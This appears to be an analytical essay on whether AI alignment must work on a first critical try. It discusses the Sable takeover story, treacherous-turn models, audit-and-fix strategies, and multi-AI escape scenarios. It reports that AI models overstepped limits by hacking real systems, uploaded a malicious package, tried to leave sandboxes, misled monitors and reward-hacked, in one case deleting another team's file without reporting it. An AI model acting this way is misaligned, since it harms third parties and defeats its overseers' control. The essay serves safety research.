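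The book's fictional scenario is the best test of whether Yudkowsky and Soares have assumed a jump. In the plot summary by the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, a company called Galvanic has just trained an AI called Sable. Unlike earlier AIs, Sable has a humanlike long-term memory, performs better when it runs on more machines in parallel, and reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 specialised chips for 16 hours to work on hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis.

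Sable spends part of the night planning its escape and takes over the world within months. Harms points out that it can't improve itself much until after it has won, which the authors intended. The scenario therefore contains no intelligence explosion before the takeover. Collier and her critics then argued over how much else changes during the night.

| | Before the night | During the night |
|---|---|---|
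| Wish to avoid retraining | AIs had shown such thoughts since 2024 | Sable has them too |
| Plan for escape | Earlier AIs had no successful plan | Sable finds one that works |
| Control over its own training | Collier finds no earlier AI in the story that had it | Sable deliberately changes itself to gain new skills |
| Reasoning in numbers | Galvanic's engineers built it in | Sable develops concepts that the monitoring tools can't follow |
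| Safeguards | "Clever tricks" had contained earlier AIs | The tricks fail |

One commenter thought the advance in the book's story looked like an ordinary new generation of AI, similar to the step from OpenAI's GPT-4 to GPT-5. The newer model could run code and search the internet. OpenAI had trained it by rewarding it on problems with checkable answers and had given it a scratchpad for its reasoning. Much of its training data came from a larger, slower AI. An outsider might have called each of these a breakthrough, and the commenter guessed that they first worked together in one big training run with little supervision. The commenter expected real progress to be only a little more continuous than in the story.

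Bensinger reports that the authors modelled the 16-hour run on o3, an OpenAI model that had recently been tested on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. He thinks the field regularly advances in steps of this size, which add up to fairly smooth curves. He called the Riemann hypothesis a good guess for "tomorrow's version" of ARC-AGI.

The comparison with GPT-5 is convincing about the engineering, but less so about the timing. OpenAI's changes separate two generations of models, while Sable's decisive changes come in a one-night run after its main training. In the comments on *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher called this run a "cherry on top" of all the earlier training, and didn't believe that an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after such a run. If Galvanic had trained Sable on the same chips for three months, the 16-hour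 run would have added less than 1% to the total computation.

Another participant replied that methods that work at a small scale often stop working at a larger one. For example, an AI trained on an imperfect measure of success may improve at first and then learn to exploit the measure. Such examples make an unexpected failure fairly believable, but don't explain why it would happen on the same night as a successful escape plan.

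A safeguard can also fail without any jump in ability. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an alarm that detects thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts but misses thoughts about lightning once the thinker starts to explain it by electricity and air pressure. In a real example they give, companies trained chatbots in English in late 2022 to refuse requests for drug recipes, and in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese. One commenter imagined a humourless overseer who no longer understands an AI once it learns sarcasm.

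But everyone survived the Portuguese requests, and the companies could study what had gone wrong. Collier asked why such lessons wouldn't help to contain Sable, if Sable is only a stronger version of earlier AIs. She thought Yudkowsky and Soares answered this mostly through their choice of adjectives. They call the AI's abilities "deep" and the safeguards "shallow", which leads the reader to expect the safeguards to fail.

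Harms seems right that Sable's takeover doesn't need an intelligence explosion, but Collier also seems right that the story contains a jump, because a workable plan, control over training and a failure of monitoring all arrive together. Yudkowsky and Soares could have spread these changes over a year, but that would have given Galvanic a year to notice them.

Their supplement suggests how they might continue that slower story. In *Will there be warning shots?* they predict that when AIs try a little harder to escape, it won't be news, and that a slightly more competent attempt later will seem familiar too. They also think there may be no clearly alarming behaviour while AIs are still too weak to be dangerous. If warnings do come, the prospect of people ignoring them is a serious reason to expect failure, but those people would have wasted several chances rather than had only one.

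### One new soldier a day

The philosopher Will MacAskill made a similar criticism of the book in a review on X. In a passage quoted under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, he wrote that sudden, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely, though AI might go from automating AI research to true superintelligence in months or years. He complained that Yudkowsky and Soares skip from current models to a strong superintelligence. He considers the period in between crucial because people would learn what the first superintelligences will be like and could use each generation of AI to help align the next.

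Bensinger replied with an example about a ruler who gives a general one new soldier a day and concludes that the general can never stage a coup. No single soldier makes much difference, but one day the general will have enough. Tests done while the general is too weak to win don't reliably show what he will do once he can. The ruler might even read the general's mind and train him to stop wondering whether a coup would succeed yet, but that training would still have to work on the day when a coup would succeed.

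The example shows how there can be a critical try without a sudden jump. Yudkowsky made the same argument in the discussion of *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writing that continuous motion from Before to After "does not change the need to generalize across them". Another participant replied that the two periods could still be similar in the ways that matter. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, the participant said, and such an abstract argument can't show that AI is different.

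Continuity helps more with some dangers than with others. If the general becomes crueller as his army grows, the ruler has a good chance of noticing, because the general will be almost the same person the day before he can win as the day after. But if the general has been planning a coup all along, he has just as much reason to hide it the day before.

The alignment researcher in that discussion thought such long concealment unlikely. Between being a mock dictator and a real one, Bob would be an intern, then a manager, then the mayor of a town and the governor of a province. A treacherous Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly throughout, while still making mistakes in other work. The researcher expected to see increasingly large failures, and thought that if people explained them all away, they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

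Bensinger doubts that the extra time would make much difference. He compares a soft takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff, and a hard one to driving off a 2,000-foot cliff. He is gloomier than Harms, who thinks going slowly is broadly helpful. The analogy assumes that alignment is much too hard for people to solve in the extra time. Bensinger argues for this separately, saying that companies patch bad behaviour without understanding its causes, and that an AI too weak to notice its own misaligned goals is probably too weak to do the necessary research. Both claims need evidence beyond the analogy.

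He also warns against relying on smooth progress. He notes that Christiano gave a hard takeoff a 30% chance in 2018, and said in 2022 that he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics. Christiano then lost the bet. Smooth gains in measured ability also may not produce smooth gains in power. These are good reasons not to stake everyone's life on a gradual takeoff, but they don't support the claim that a gradual takeoff would almost certainly end in disaster.

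MacAskill answered that Bensinger had misread him as wanting a race to superintelligence. He expects AI research to speed up enormously once AIs can do it, and his best guess is three to five years of progress in one year. He put the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, with his own estimate at the low end. He asked how anyone can be so confident, if present work is merely insufficient, that all future work will be insufficient too, even with more time and help from AIs close to human level.

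### Possible, likely or certain

By then much of the argument was about how certain disaster was. Collier objected to the claim that every plan must fail, and said she would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. Harms agreed that the book doesn't show that disaster is certain, but he still hoped it would persuade people that superintelligence is extremely dangerous. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky and Soares meant only that disaster was the obvious prediction unless people learned something surprising.

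The authors sometimes limit their claim to a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. Harms thought it would be silly to retreat to that version, because the outcome depends on how good people are at alignment when someone builds the AI. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who liked most of the book, expects the world to have changed in important ways by then. Mowshowitz replied that Shlegeris hadn't said which changes would save anyone, and that the authors allow for a change of course but don't expect one soon. A long, gradual approach to superintelligence would at least give people more time to make such changes.

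The table applies the simple model of corrections from the discussion of the critical try to each level of confidence. It gives the largest share of the remaining risk that each correction could remove for the claim to hold at that level. The model assumes two corrections in a one-year takeoff and fifteen in the gradual series of economic doublings.

| Claim about the critical try | Chance of failure | Largest share with 2 corrections | Largest share with 15 corrections |
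|---|---|---|---|
| Failure is a serious possibility | At least 10% | 68% | 14% |
| Failure is likely | At least 50% | 29% | 4.5% |
| Failure is almost certain | At least 99% | 0.5% | 0.07% |

The first claim doesn't depend on a jump, since it holds even after fifteen fairly useful corrections. The second doesn't either, but anyone who defends it without a jump has to argue that people will learn slowly from weaker AIs or fail to use what they learn.

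Near-certainty is much harder to defend without a jump. A large enough jump would make most earlier lessons useless and leave little time for new ones. If progress is gradual, Yudkowsky and Soares must show that fifteen rounds of correction would achieve almost nothing, perhaps because AIs would hide their goals, the problem is too hard or companies wouldn't slow down. Collier therefore overstates her case when she says their argument requires a discontinuity, but she is right that without one they need an equally strong premise.

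## Whether failures of weaker systems teach enough about stronger ones

If AI improves gradually, the claim that alignment must work on the first try depends mainly on how poorly lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. Those lessons could fail even without a sudden jump in ability. A misaligned AI might behave well until it was strong enough to win a conflict with people, or an AI might gain an option that no weaker AI had and prefer it to what people wanted.

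### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which AI seems to get safer for years as it gets smarter. Driverless vehicles crash less as their software improves, and military robots kill fewer bystanders. People conclude from these real data that a smarter AI is a safer one. Researchers then test a more general AI in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the outside world, and its behaviour also improves as they make it more intelligent. After they release it, the AI turns against them, in what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

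A weak AI may cooperate because it fears being shut down. It may also gain more by trading with people than it could take by force, as *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the Alignment Forum, points out. Both reasons disappear once the AI is strong enough.

An AI's behaviour can switch suddenly even while its ability rises smoothly. Suppose a misaligned AI values a successful takeover at 100, continued cooperation at 55 and a failed attempt at 0, and each version's chance of success is 10 percentage points higher than the last version's. If that chance is p, an attempt is worth 100p on average, so the AI should try only when p is above 55%.

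| Version | Chance that a takeover would succeed | What the AI does if it knows its chances exactly | Chance that it tries if it often misjudges them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Cooperates | 1% |
| 2 | 20% | Cooperates | 4% |
| 3 | 30% | Cooperates | 11% |
| 4 | 40% | Cooperates | 23% |
| 5 | 50% | Cooperates | 40% |
| 6 | 60% | Tries to take over | 60% |

If the AI knows its chances of success, developers see five well-behaved versions, and that record gives them no reason to expect the sixth to behave differently.

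In the last column, each version's estimate of its chances is off by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If each version makes at most one attempt, there is a 36% chance that one of the first five tries too early and fails, which gives people a warning. There is a 25% chance that the first attempt comes early and succeeds, and a 39% chance that no version before version 6 makes an attempt. Bad judgement in weak AIs gives people only limited help, because most of the mistaken attempts come from versions that already have a fair chance of succeeding.

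This mechanism assumes that every version of the AI has the wrong goals, cares about what it could get later, understands that people would correct it if it misbehaved now, and pretends to be aligned through every test. A misaligned AI that lacked any of the other three traits would be much more likely to reveal its misalignment.

*High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, distinguishes an AI that deliberately conceals bad behavior from one that sincerely behaves well while people are in charge but might behave differently once they aren't. Karnofsky compares the first to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who looked unusually clean because he was unusually good at hiding his drug use. The second resembles the case of Bob, the would-be dictator.

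### Options that a weaker AI doesn't have

Bostrom's other route to a treacherous turn needs no deception at first. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being pleasant and earning money. Once it is clever enough, it can do this more effectively by putting electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Yudkowsky's example of an AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces goes wrong in the same way.

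Suppose that helpful work scores 90 on the AI's measure of the sponsor's happiness, and putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain scores 100. A weak AI does the helpful work because it has no higher-scoring option, while a stronger AI with the same goal uses the electrodes. The argument assumes that the goal differs from what people intended, that the difference doesn't show up among the options a weak AI has, and that the AI pursues its goal hard enough to use any means that scores higher. An AI that had also learned to refuse means such as electrodes wouldn't switch.

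The two mechanisms need different tests. An AI that is waiting to strike already has a plan, which developers might find if they could read its internal processing. If the AI has never thought of the electrodes, there is no plan to find, but it also has nothing to hide, so developers could describe the option to it and learn something from its answer. But Bostrom points out that if such an AI thought of the electrodes while people could still stop it, it might keep the idea to itself.

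In a later essay on how to give AIs safe motives, Carlsmith calls the need to predict behaviour in dangerous situations from safe tests "generalization without room for mistakes". He thinks such predictions aren't always hard. For example, he is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given a good opportunity, though the friend has never had one. With AI, developers may be unable to tell good behaviour from bad even in a safe test, and the AI may be working against them. He thinks the rest would be much easier if they could rule out that the AI was faking good behaviour, because they could then study similar changes of situation in safe settings.

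### Why neighbouring systems could still teach a lot

Version 6 in the example differs from version 5 by a few points of ability. If developers trained them in similar ways, the two probably have similar goals and internal workings, and only the result of a comparison has changed. A method that reveals version 5's goals should then work nearly as well on version 6. Continuity helps gradualists most in this way, though it does little for someone who only watches behaviour and can't find out what causes it.

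Karnofsky calls one such method "digital neuroscience". He gave roughly even odds that researchers would manage a basic version, such as detecting that an AI is being deceptive, if they had less than a decade before AI transformed the world. He also warned that the method could fail, because developers who reject every AI whose internals look unsafe may end up selecting one whose internals only look safe.

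Carlsmith expects studying behaviour alone to teach us a great deal. People understand one another mostly by watching what others do, and experiments on people are slow, expensive and limited by ethics. AI developers can test the same system in an enormous number of situations at computer speed, change one detail at a time to see which ones matter, and repeat the tests at every stage of training. Critics of the gradualist view can accept all this and still point out that all of those situations are safe.

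Weaker AIs can also help people check stronger ones. Karnofsky borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are honest and some are thieves. The child can't judge them alone, but might get them to criticise one another, and would then only have to check some basic facts. If AI improves gradually, the checker never has to be much weaker than the AI it checks. This kind of checking fails if the checkers share the fault they are looking for, or collude with the AI they are checking.

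### A strategy of catching and fixing

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from 2025, develops these hopes into a plan. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Even if developers can't solve alignment, the essay argues, they can catch misalignment and fix it. The plan is for AI with roughly the abilities of a human expert, and it works as a loop:

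1. Developers take a general model and train it further to be helpful, honest and harmless.
2. They audit it several times along the way with many largely independent methods, such as examining its internals and trying to provoke bad behaviour.
3. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again.
4. When the audits find nothing more, they release the model but keep monitoring it. A new warning sends them back to step 3.

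The essay's hypothesis is that this loop will probably end after a fairly small number of attempts, and that a model that gets through it is very likely to be aligned, because a misaligned one would have to get past about half a dozen good methods at once. If each method misses 30% of misaligned models and the misses are independent, only about 0.07% (0.3^6) of misaligned models get past all six. But if every method misses the same models, 30% get past all six.

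A simple model shows what else the hypothesis depends on. Let a be the share of training attempts that produce an aligned model, and let m be the chance that a misaligned model passes every audit. Assume that aligned models always pass. The chance that the model which finally passes is misaligned is then

(1 − a)m / (a + (1 − a)m).

With m at 1%, the results are:

| Share of attempts that produce an aligned model | Average number of attempts until one passes | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
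|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 10% | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |

Passing the same audits is strong evidence that a model is aligned if aligned models are common, and almost no evidence if they are rare. Developers don't know which is true, but if they have already failed forty times, aligned models are probably rare. The essay also argues that a long series of failures is worrying because every change that gets a model past the audits selects somewhat for models that evade them, which raises m. Developers with excellent versions of every method might be able to repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, but if they have only two or three methods, a handful of attempts could be too many.

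*Putting up Bumpers* recommends that a team with full knowledge of the audits try to build a misaligned model that survives them. If the team succeeds, the audits need work, but failure is only indirect evidence of safety because a model can be misaligned in so many other ways.

Anthropic said in the essay that it had so far seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly couldn't have caught. As an example of the loop in action, it cited audits of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, which found the model cheating on coding tasks. Anthropic reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it. This was a modest example, and the strategy faced a harder test in 2026.

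### Models that said they were in a simulation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems. Each happened during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, because an outside partner had misconfigured the exercises.

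In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into an outside system but stopped when it identified its target as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other people's systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

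People easily survived all four failures, and PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic took much longer to notice what its own models had done. It found the January 2026 Opus 4.6 incident in August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. It then searched 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. A one-year takeoff would leave time for at most one correction if noticing a failure took seven months.

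Understanding the failures was harder still. When Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise. About six weeks later, it no longer accepted this explanation for Mythos 5. Researchers had shown separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for about 1% of the evidence.

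The researchers also restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to the upload and gave it stronger evidence that the system was real. Statements that the target might be real then appeared in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time in either case. It gave up that route completely only when a line of text stated outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

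This is some of the best evidence so far on whether models treat tests differently from reality. An AI planning a treacherous turn would behave well in tests and badly once its actions had real effects, but Mythos 5 did harm while saying that it was in a test. When Anthropic later recreated the scenario in a simulation, the model never committed severe harm in a run where it described both the computers and the people as real. Tests might therefore overstate the danger, except that in the original incident the model had mistaken the real internet for a simulation. There was also weaker evidence for the more familiar worry that models act differently when they think they are being watched. When the question came as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, Mythos 5 admitted in 27% of its answers that it might be causing real harm, compared with 13% otherwise.

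Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the four cases and no attempt to hide evidence. The incident Christiano described in Toronto, in which an agent hid what it had done, was separate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that it happened in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given the model internet access. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents running on OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions online.

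Karnofsky had worried that AI systems were too weak to show the behaviour researchers most needed to study, much as mice are a poor guide to human medicine. AI systems are much less limited in this way now, but people see this kind of failure only from AIs that don't wait for a better opportunity. None of the models had to decide whether to take over the world, because none of them could have done it.

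The incidents also cast doubt on the strategy of catching misalignment before release. Anthropic's audits did not reveal a problem this severe, and the company had never tested a model on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Weaker models had mixed results as monitors. A monitor built on the older Opus 4.8 would have flagged the Opus 4.7 incident but would probably have missed the Mythos 5 one, because the stronger model's faulty reasoning misled it too. Newer monitors that can halt a model while it is acting reliably caught the behaviour when Anthropic tested them on it.

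### Whether the repair held in later models

Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause, but it found a decision it now regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on some tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and was rewarded on them only for accepting failure. Anthropic had weak evidence that such tasks made the model lazy, and its employees found the version trained without them more usable, so it released that version. Anthropic's tests at the time showed only a small difference in alignment between the two.

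Researchers later resumed training Mythos 5 from a midpoint, using a wider range of these tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore had a partial remedy available before the incident but left it out, which shows that people can fail to use a lesson even when it transfers to a stronger system.

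To test later models, Anthropic built simulated versions of the hacking exercise and of other tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The table shows the share of runs in which each model did something severely harmful or tried to escape the sandbox.

| Claude model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
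| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 behaves much better than Mythos 5 on both measures, and it is the most capable model Anthropic compared. The improvement on the sandbox tasks looks like a real trend, but in the hacking exercise the newest models are no better than Opus 4.6. The fix therefore seems to have removed whatever was unusual about Mythos 5 and left the ordinary problem in place. The percentages are rough. An AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models that said they were in a simulation were right.

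These results are good evidence that a fix can carry over to the next model from the same developer. They are weaker evidence about the model after that, and very little evidence about an AI able to take over. Anthropic wrote the tests after it knew what had gone wrong, and has since made them part of its standard pre-release checks. If developers now change their training whenever a model fails these tests, passing them will gradually become less informative.

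Newer models also do not always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports on pre-release tests of the model. In simulations with its cybersecurity filters turned off, GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks more often than the earlier OpenAI models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

### What cheating on small tasks predicts

Cheating is much more common than break-ins, so researchers can measure it more precisely. An AI is "reward hacking" when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing what people wanted. In a July 2026 analysis of cybersecurity tests, AISI counted as cheating any action that broke an explicit rule or went outside the permitted scope. An AI monitor read each model's reasoning and actions. It could miss some cheating, so the rates are lower bounds. The Decoder reported that every frontier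 model in the analysis tried to cheat. Some did so despite knowing the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers more ordinary work. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) describes one of the scenarios in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Gray Swan asked an agent to free up storage space that several teams shared, and the agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and never reported the deletion.

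OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports a rate of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and the highest rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

This sort of failure poses no danger that people notice, and Gray Swan can detect it automatically. The wide spread in rates suggests that some developers have learned to reduce it. Nobody has eliminated it, and at a rate of 0.8%, a million runs would still include about 8,000 cheats. AISI also warned that cheating could do more damage as models become more capable, even at a constant rate. If a new model cheats half as often but each cheat does three times as much harm, the average harm per run rises by half.

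Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that these rates predict something about more serious situations, and Anthropic has some experimental support for it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the attack. None of its eight ordinary models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. Learning to cheat on training tasks had made the model more likely to commit a much larger offence.

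That is worrying, but it also means that developers can learn something about large failures by studying small ones. High rates of cheating are much more informative than low ones. If a model cheats half the time, its developers can see the problem and work on it. A rate near zero is ambiguous, because the model may be well aligned or may be waiting for a better opportunity.

Agents may also keep cheating after a cheat is caught. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six frontier models, with 20,111 agents in total. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. When it contained a cheat that had been accepted, 94% did. Rejecting the cheat helped less than one would expect, because 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. Cheating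 also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record.

In these experiments, the behaviour spread even though somebody had noticed the failure and understood it. The results show that a developer running thousands of agents together needs to do more than block the bad output. They don't show that retraining would fail, because nobody retrained Vaid's agents after each cheat.

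### Where the lessons may run out

*Putting up Bumpers* says its strategy may not work for AIs that reason much better than people. Existing training methods may stop producing aligned models at that point, so the loop of training and auditing might never end. If it did end, developers would have less reason to trust the result, because such an AI might get past the audits in ways no human tester had thought of. The essay expresses the hope that AIs at the level of human experts will by then be doing much of the safety research.

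Carlsmith gives another reason lessons may become scarcer as AI improves. The more an AI can do, the fewer situations are safe to test it in, even though developers most need to understand the most capable systems. With an AI that is extremely good at manipulation, for example, even a long conversation could be dangerous.

Lessons from different periods are therefore probably not equally useful. In Christiano's series of economic doublings, with six months for each correction, eight of the fifteen corrections come during the first four years, when AIs are least like the dangerous AI. If those eight each removed only 2% of the remaining risk and the other seven each removed 20%, the chance of failure would be about 18%, compared with 4% if all fifteen removed 20%. The chance would be higher still if the last few corrections also transferred badly because the AI had begun to hide its goals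 or had options nobody could safely test.

Carlsmith thinks developers would also learn something important about whether their methods work if the first AI able to take over turned out to be safe, and that they might then have a powerful assistant for the next attempt.

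## Whether the claim needs one AI to pull ahead

When Hanson tried to wrap up the 2008 debate, he wrote that "the real sticking point" seemed to be locality. He could accept an AI industry growing very quickly, but not a single AI outpacing all the others. Most arguments for a critical try also involve one AI that is stronger than everybody else. If power stays spread among many AIs, the others might be able to stop one that goes wrong, giving people a second chance.

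### Many AIs under one set of laws

People cooperate in small groups partly because they evolved to feel bonds with family and friends. Hanson thought these feelings did little to hold a whole economy together. In the posts that he and Yudkowsky reprint, he explained large-scale cooperation by interests and institutions. People dislike risk, they mostly compete for resources that fighting would destroy, and property rights let them make deals that benefit both sides. None of this requires people to care about one another, so he expected it to work for AIs too.

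He applied this first to software copies of human brains, which he expected to fill most of the economy. He argued that the copies wouldn't exterminate humans, mainly because doing so would threaten the institutions that kept the peace among the copies. Liability and insurance would make AI developers careful early on, and later the AIs would have their own reasons to uphold the law.

Hanson didn't expect humans to stay important. He described "ancients" who live on the margins of a much richer world, on income from assets such as land or sunlight. He thought later generations would refuse to enforce property rights that gave a few ancients most of the world's income, but would enforce limited rights to keep the peace. Even a tiny share could be enough to live on. If the economy doubled every month, as Hanson thought possible, it would be about a billion times as large after thirty months,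 and humans with a millionth of its income would have about a thousand times what the whole world earns now.

### A country that nobody can invest in

Yudkowsky had already considered the possibility that he was wrong about locality, and that AIs would trade knowledge and code so freely that most of each AI's improvements came from other AIs. He thought humans would still not be "out of the woods", because nobody could install the improvements in biological brains, which would stay as slow as ever. Humans would be like a country that can't attract investment or adopt new technology.

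The standard reply from economists is the law of comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the stronger can concentrate on the work where its lead is largest and leave the rest to the weaker. Yudkowsky answered that this ignores the time and effort of dealing with the weaker partner. Suppose a job takes a person a day and an AI one second. If the AI needs two seconds to explain the job and check the result, it should do the job itself, even if the person works for free.

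He also told Hanson that it was much easier to argue that no single AI would pull ahead of the others than that AIs as a group wouldn't leave humans behind. He thought that if AIs had no built-in concern for people, writing humans out of the system would be "a trivial coordination problem" for them. He expected AIs to cooperate better than selfish people could, because an AI could watch all its investments at once and read the source code of its advisers.

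Hanson replied that AIs would need institutions to coordinate, and that it was "far from easy" to exterminate humans while preserving those institutions. He also asked why anyone should assume AIs would be truly selfish unless somebody specially designed them to be friendly.

Hanson's argument about institutions has some force. An AI that helps rob humans shows every other AI that property is safe only while its owner is strong. But legal systems have often protected property within one group while denying it to another, as American law did under slavery. Hanson himself expected future AIs to reject ownership claims they found excessive. Yudkowsky asked how they would do this, and Hanson said he would consider writing a post about it. AIs that can agree to cancel large human claims can presumably cancel small ones the same way.

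Small human claims on wealth may be safer only because they aren't worth fighting over. AIs would double their wealth by taking humans' share if it were half of everything, but would gain almost nothing if it were a millionth. Hanson's institutions would therefore protect people least during the transition, when humans might still own most of the world's assets but AIs already did most of the work and could win a fight.

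In AXRP's *44* (2025), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, the legal scholar Peter Salib proposes making peace more attractive to AIs by giving them the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Without such rights, he thinks, humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best to disable the other even though both lose from the conflict. With these rights, the two sides could make many small trades, and an AI that attacked would lose the gains from all later trades. But if Yudkowsky is right that people will have little to sell, the threat of losing this trade won't deter AIs for long.

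### Four kinds of decisive advantage

AIs could also disempower people without agreeing with one another to do so. Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* ties the critical try to a decisive strategic advantage over humanity and distinguishes four ways that AIs could have one. The table applies the conditions for a retry to each.

| Who could disempower humanity | What the critical try would be | How people might avoid it | Whether people could correct early failures |
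|---|---|---|---|
| One AI without help from others | The first time such an AI runs | Keep power spread out and defences strong | Only in weaker AIs |
| Several AIs that can coordinate | The first time a group that could win together is also able to organise an attempt | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and stop them from conspiring | Yes, if too few AIs join an attempt |
| Several AIs that seek power separately within a short period | The first time people couldn't recover from many such attempts close together | Very hard, since blocking communication isn't enough | Yes, if the attempts come one at a time |
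| Several AIs that seek power separately over a long period | The first time people couldn't recover even from widely spaced attempts | Notice and contain each attempt before the next | Usually, because there is time between attempts |

Carlsmith counts copies of a model as one AI if they share a history and want the same outcome for the world. By that definition, a company with a million copies of one model at work in the economy might be running a single AI. Models from two companies count as two AIs even if their goals match. The number of AIs at work is therefore a poor guide to how widely power is spread.

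It may be hard to prevent one AI from taking over without making it possible for several to take over together. People might need a superintelligent AI to defend their computers against a superintelligent hacker, another to supervise an AI assistant they can't understand, and others to match a rival's AI-run army. Suppose only agents B, C and D can stop agent A from taking over. If all four worked together, nobody could stop them.

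AIs might be unable to work together, for instance because people monitor all their communications. Carlsmith also hopes that people can rely partly on AI that doesn't act as an agent, on technology whose properties they can check, and on defences that require far fewer resources than attacks. But he thinks it likely that some group of AIs will eventually be able to coordinate a successful takeover if AI development continues unabated. Whether they would want to is a separate question, as it is for a single AI.

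### Two escapes, days or months apart

Carlsmith gives an example of AIs that seek power separately. Agent A escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto server farms in one country. Agent B later does the same in another country, perhaps without knowing that A has escaped. The interval between the escapes can decide the outcome. Suppose that:

- each AI starts with 1,000 machines and doubles its total every month;
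- people need three months to remove one escaped AI if they give it their full attention, or six months to remove two at once;
- nobody can dislodge an AI once it has 30,000 machines.

If B escapes a few days after A and people divide their effort between the two, both AIs pass 30,000 machines during the fifth month. If people deal with A first, they remove it after three months, but B grows in the meantime and passes the limit before they can finish removing it.

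If B escapes six months after A, people have already removed A, which never had more than about 8,000 machines, and have had three months to study what happened. If a full correction takes six months from A's escape, it is ready just as B would have acted, and B may never escape. Even without the correction, people can give B their full attention and remove it within three months.

In both versions, the AIs are equally capable and grow at the same speed. Neither AI would have been fatal by itself, but people can try again only if the escapes are far enough apart.

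Carlsmith gives several reasons why attempts might cluster. A war or a natural disaster could improve the chances of many AIs at once. An AI that sees another make an attempt might join in, hoping for a share of the gains, or act quickly because people are likely to tighten their controls after catching the first one. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that almost any external event could set off a large group of AIs in this way.

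### Whether a modest lead is enough

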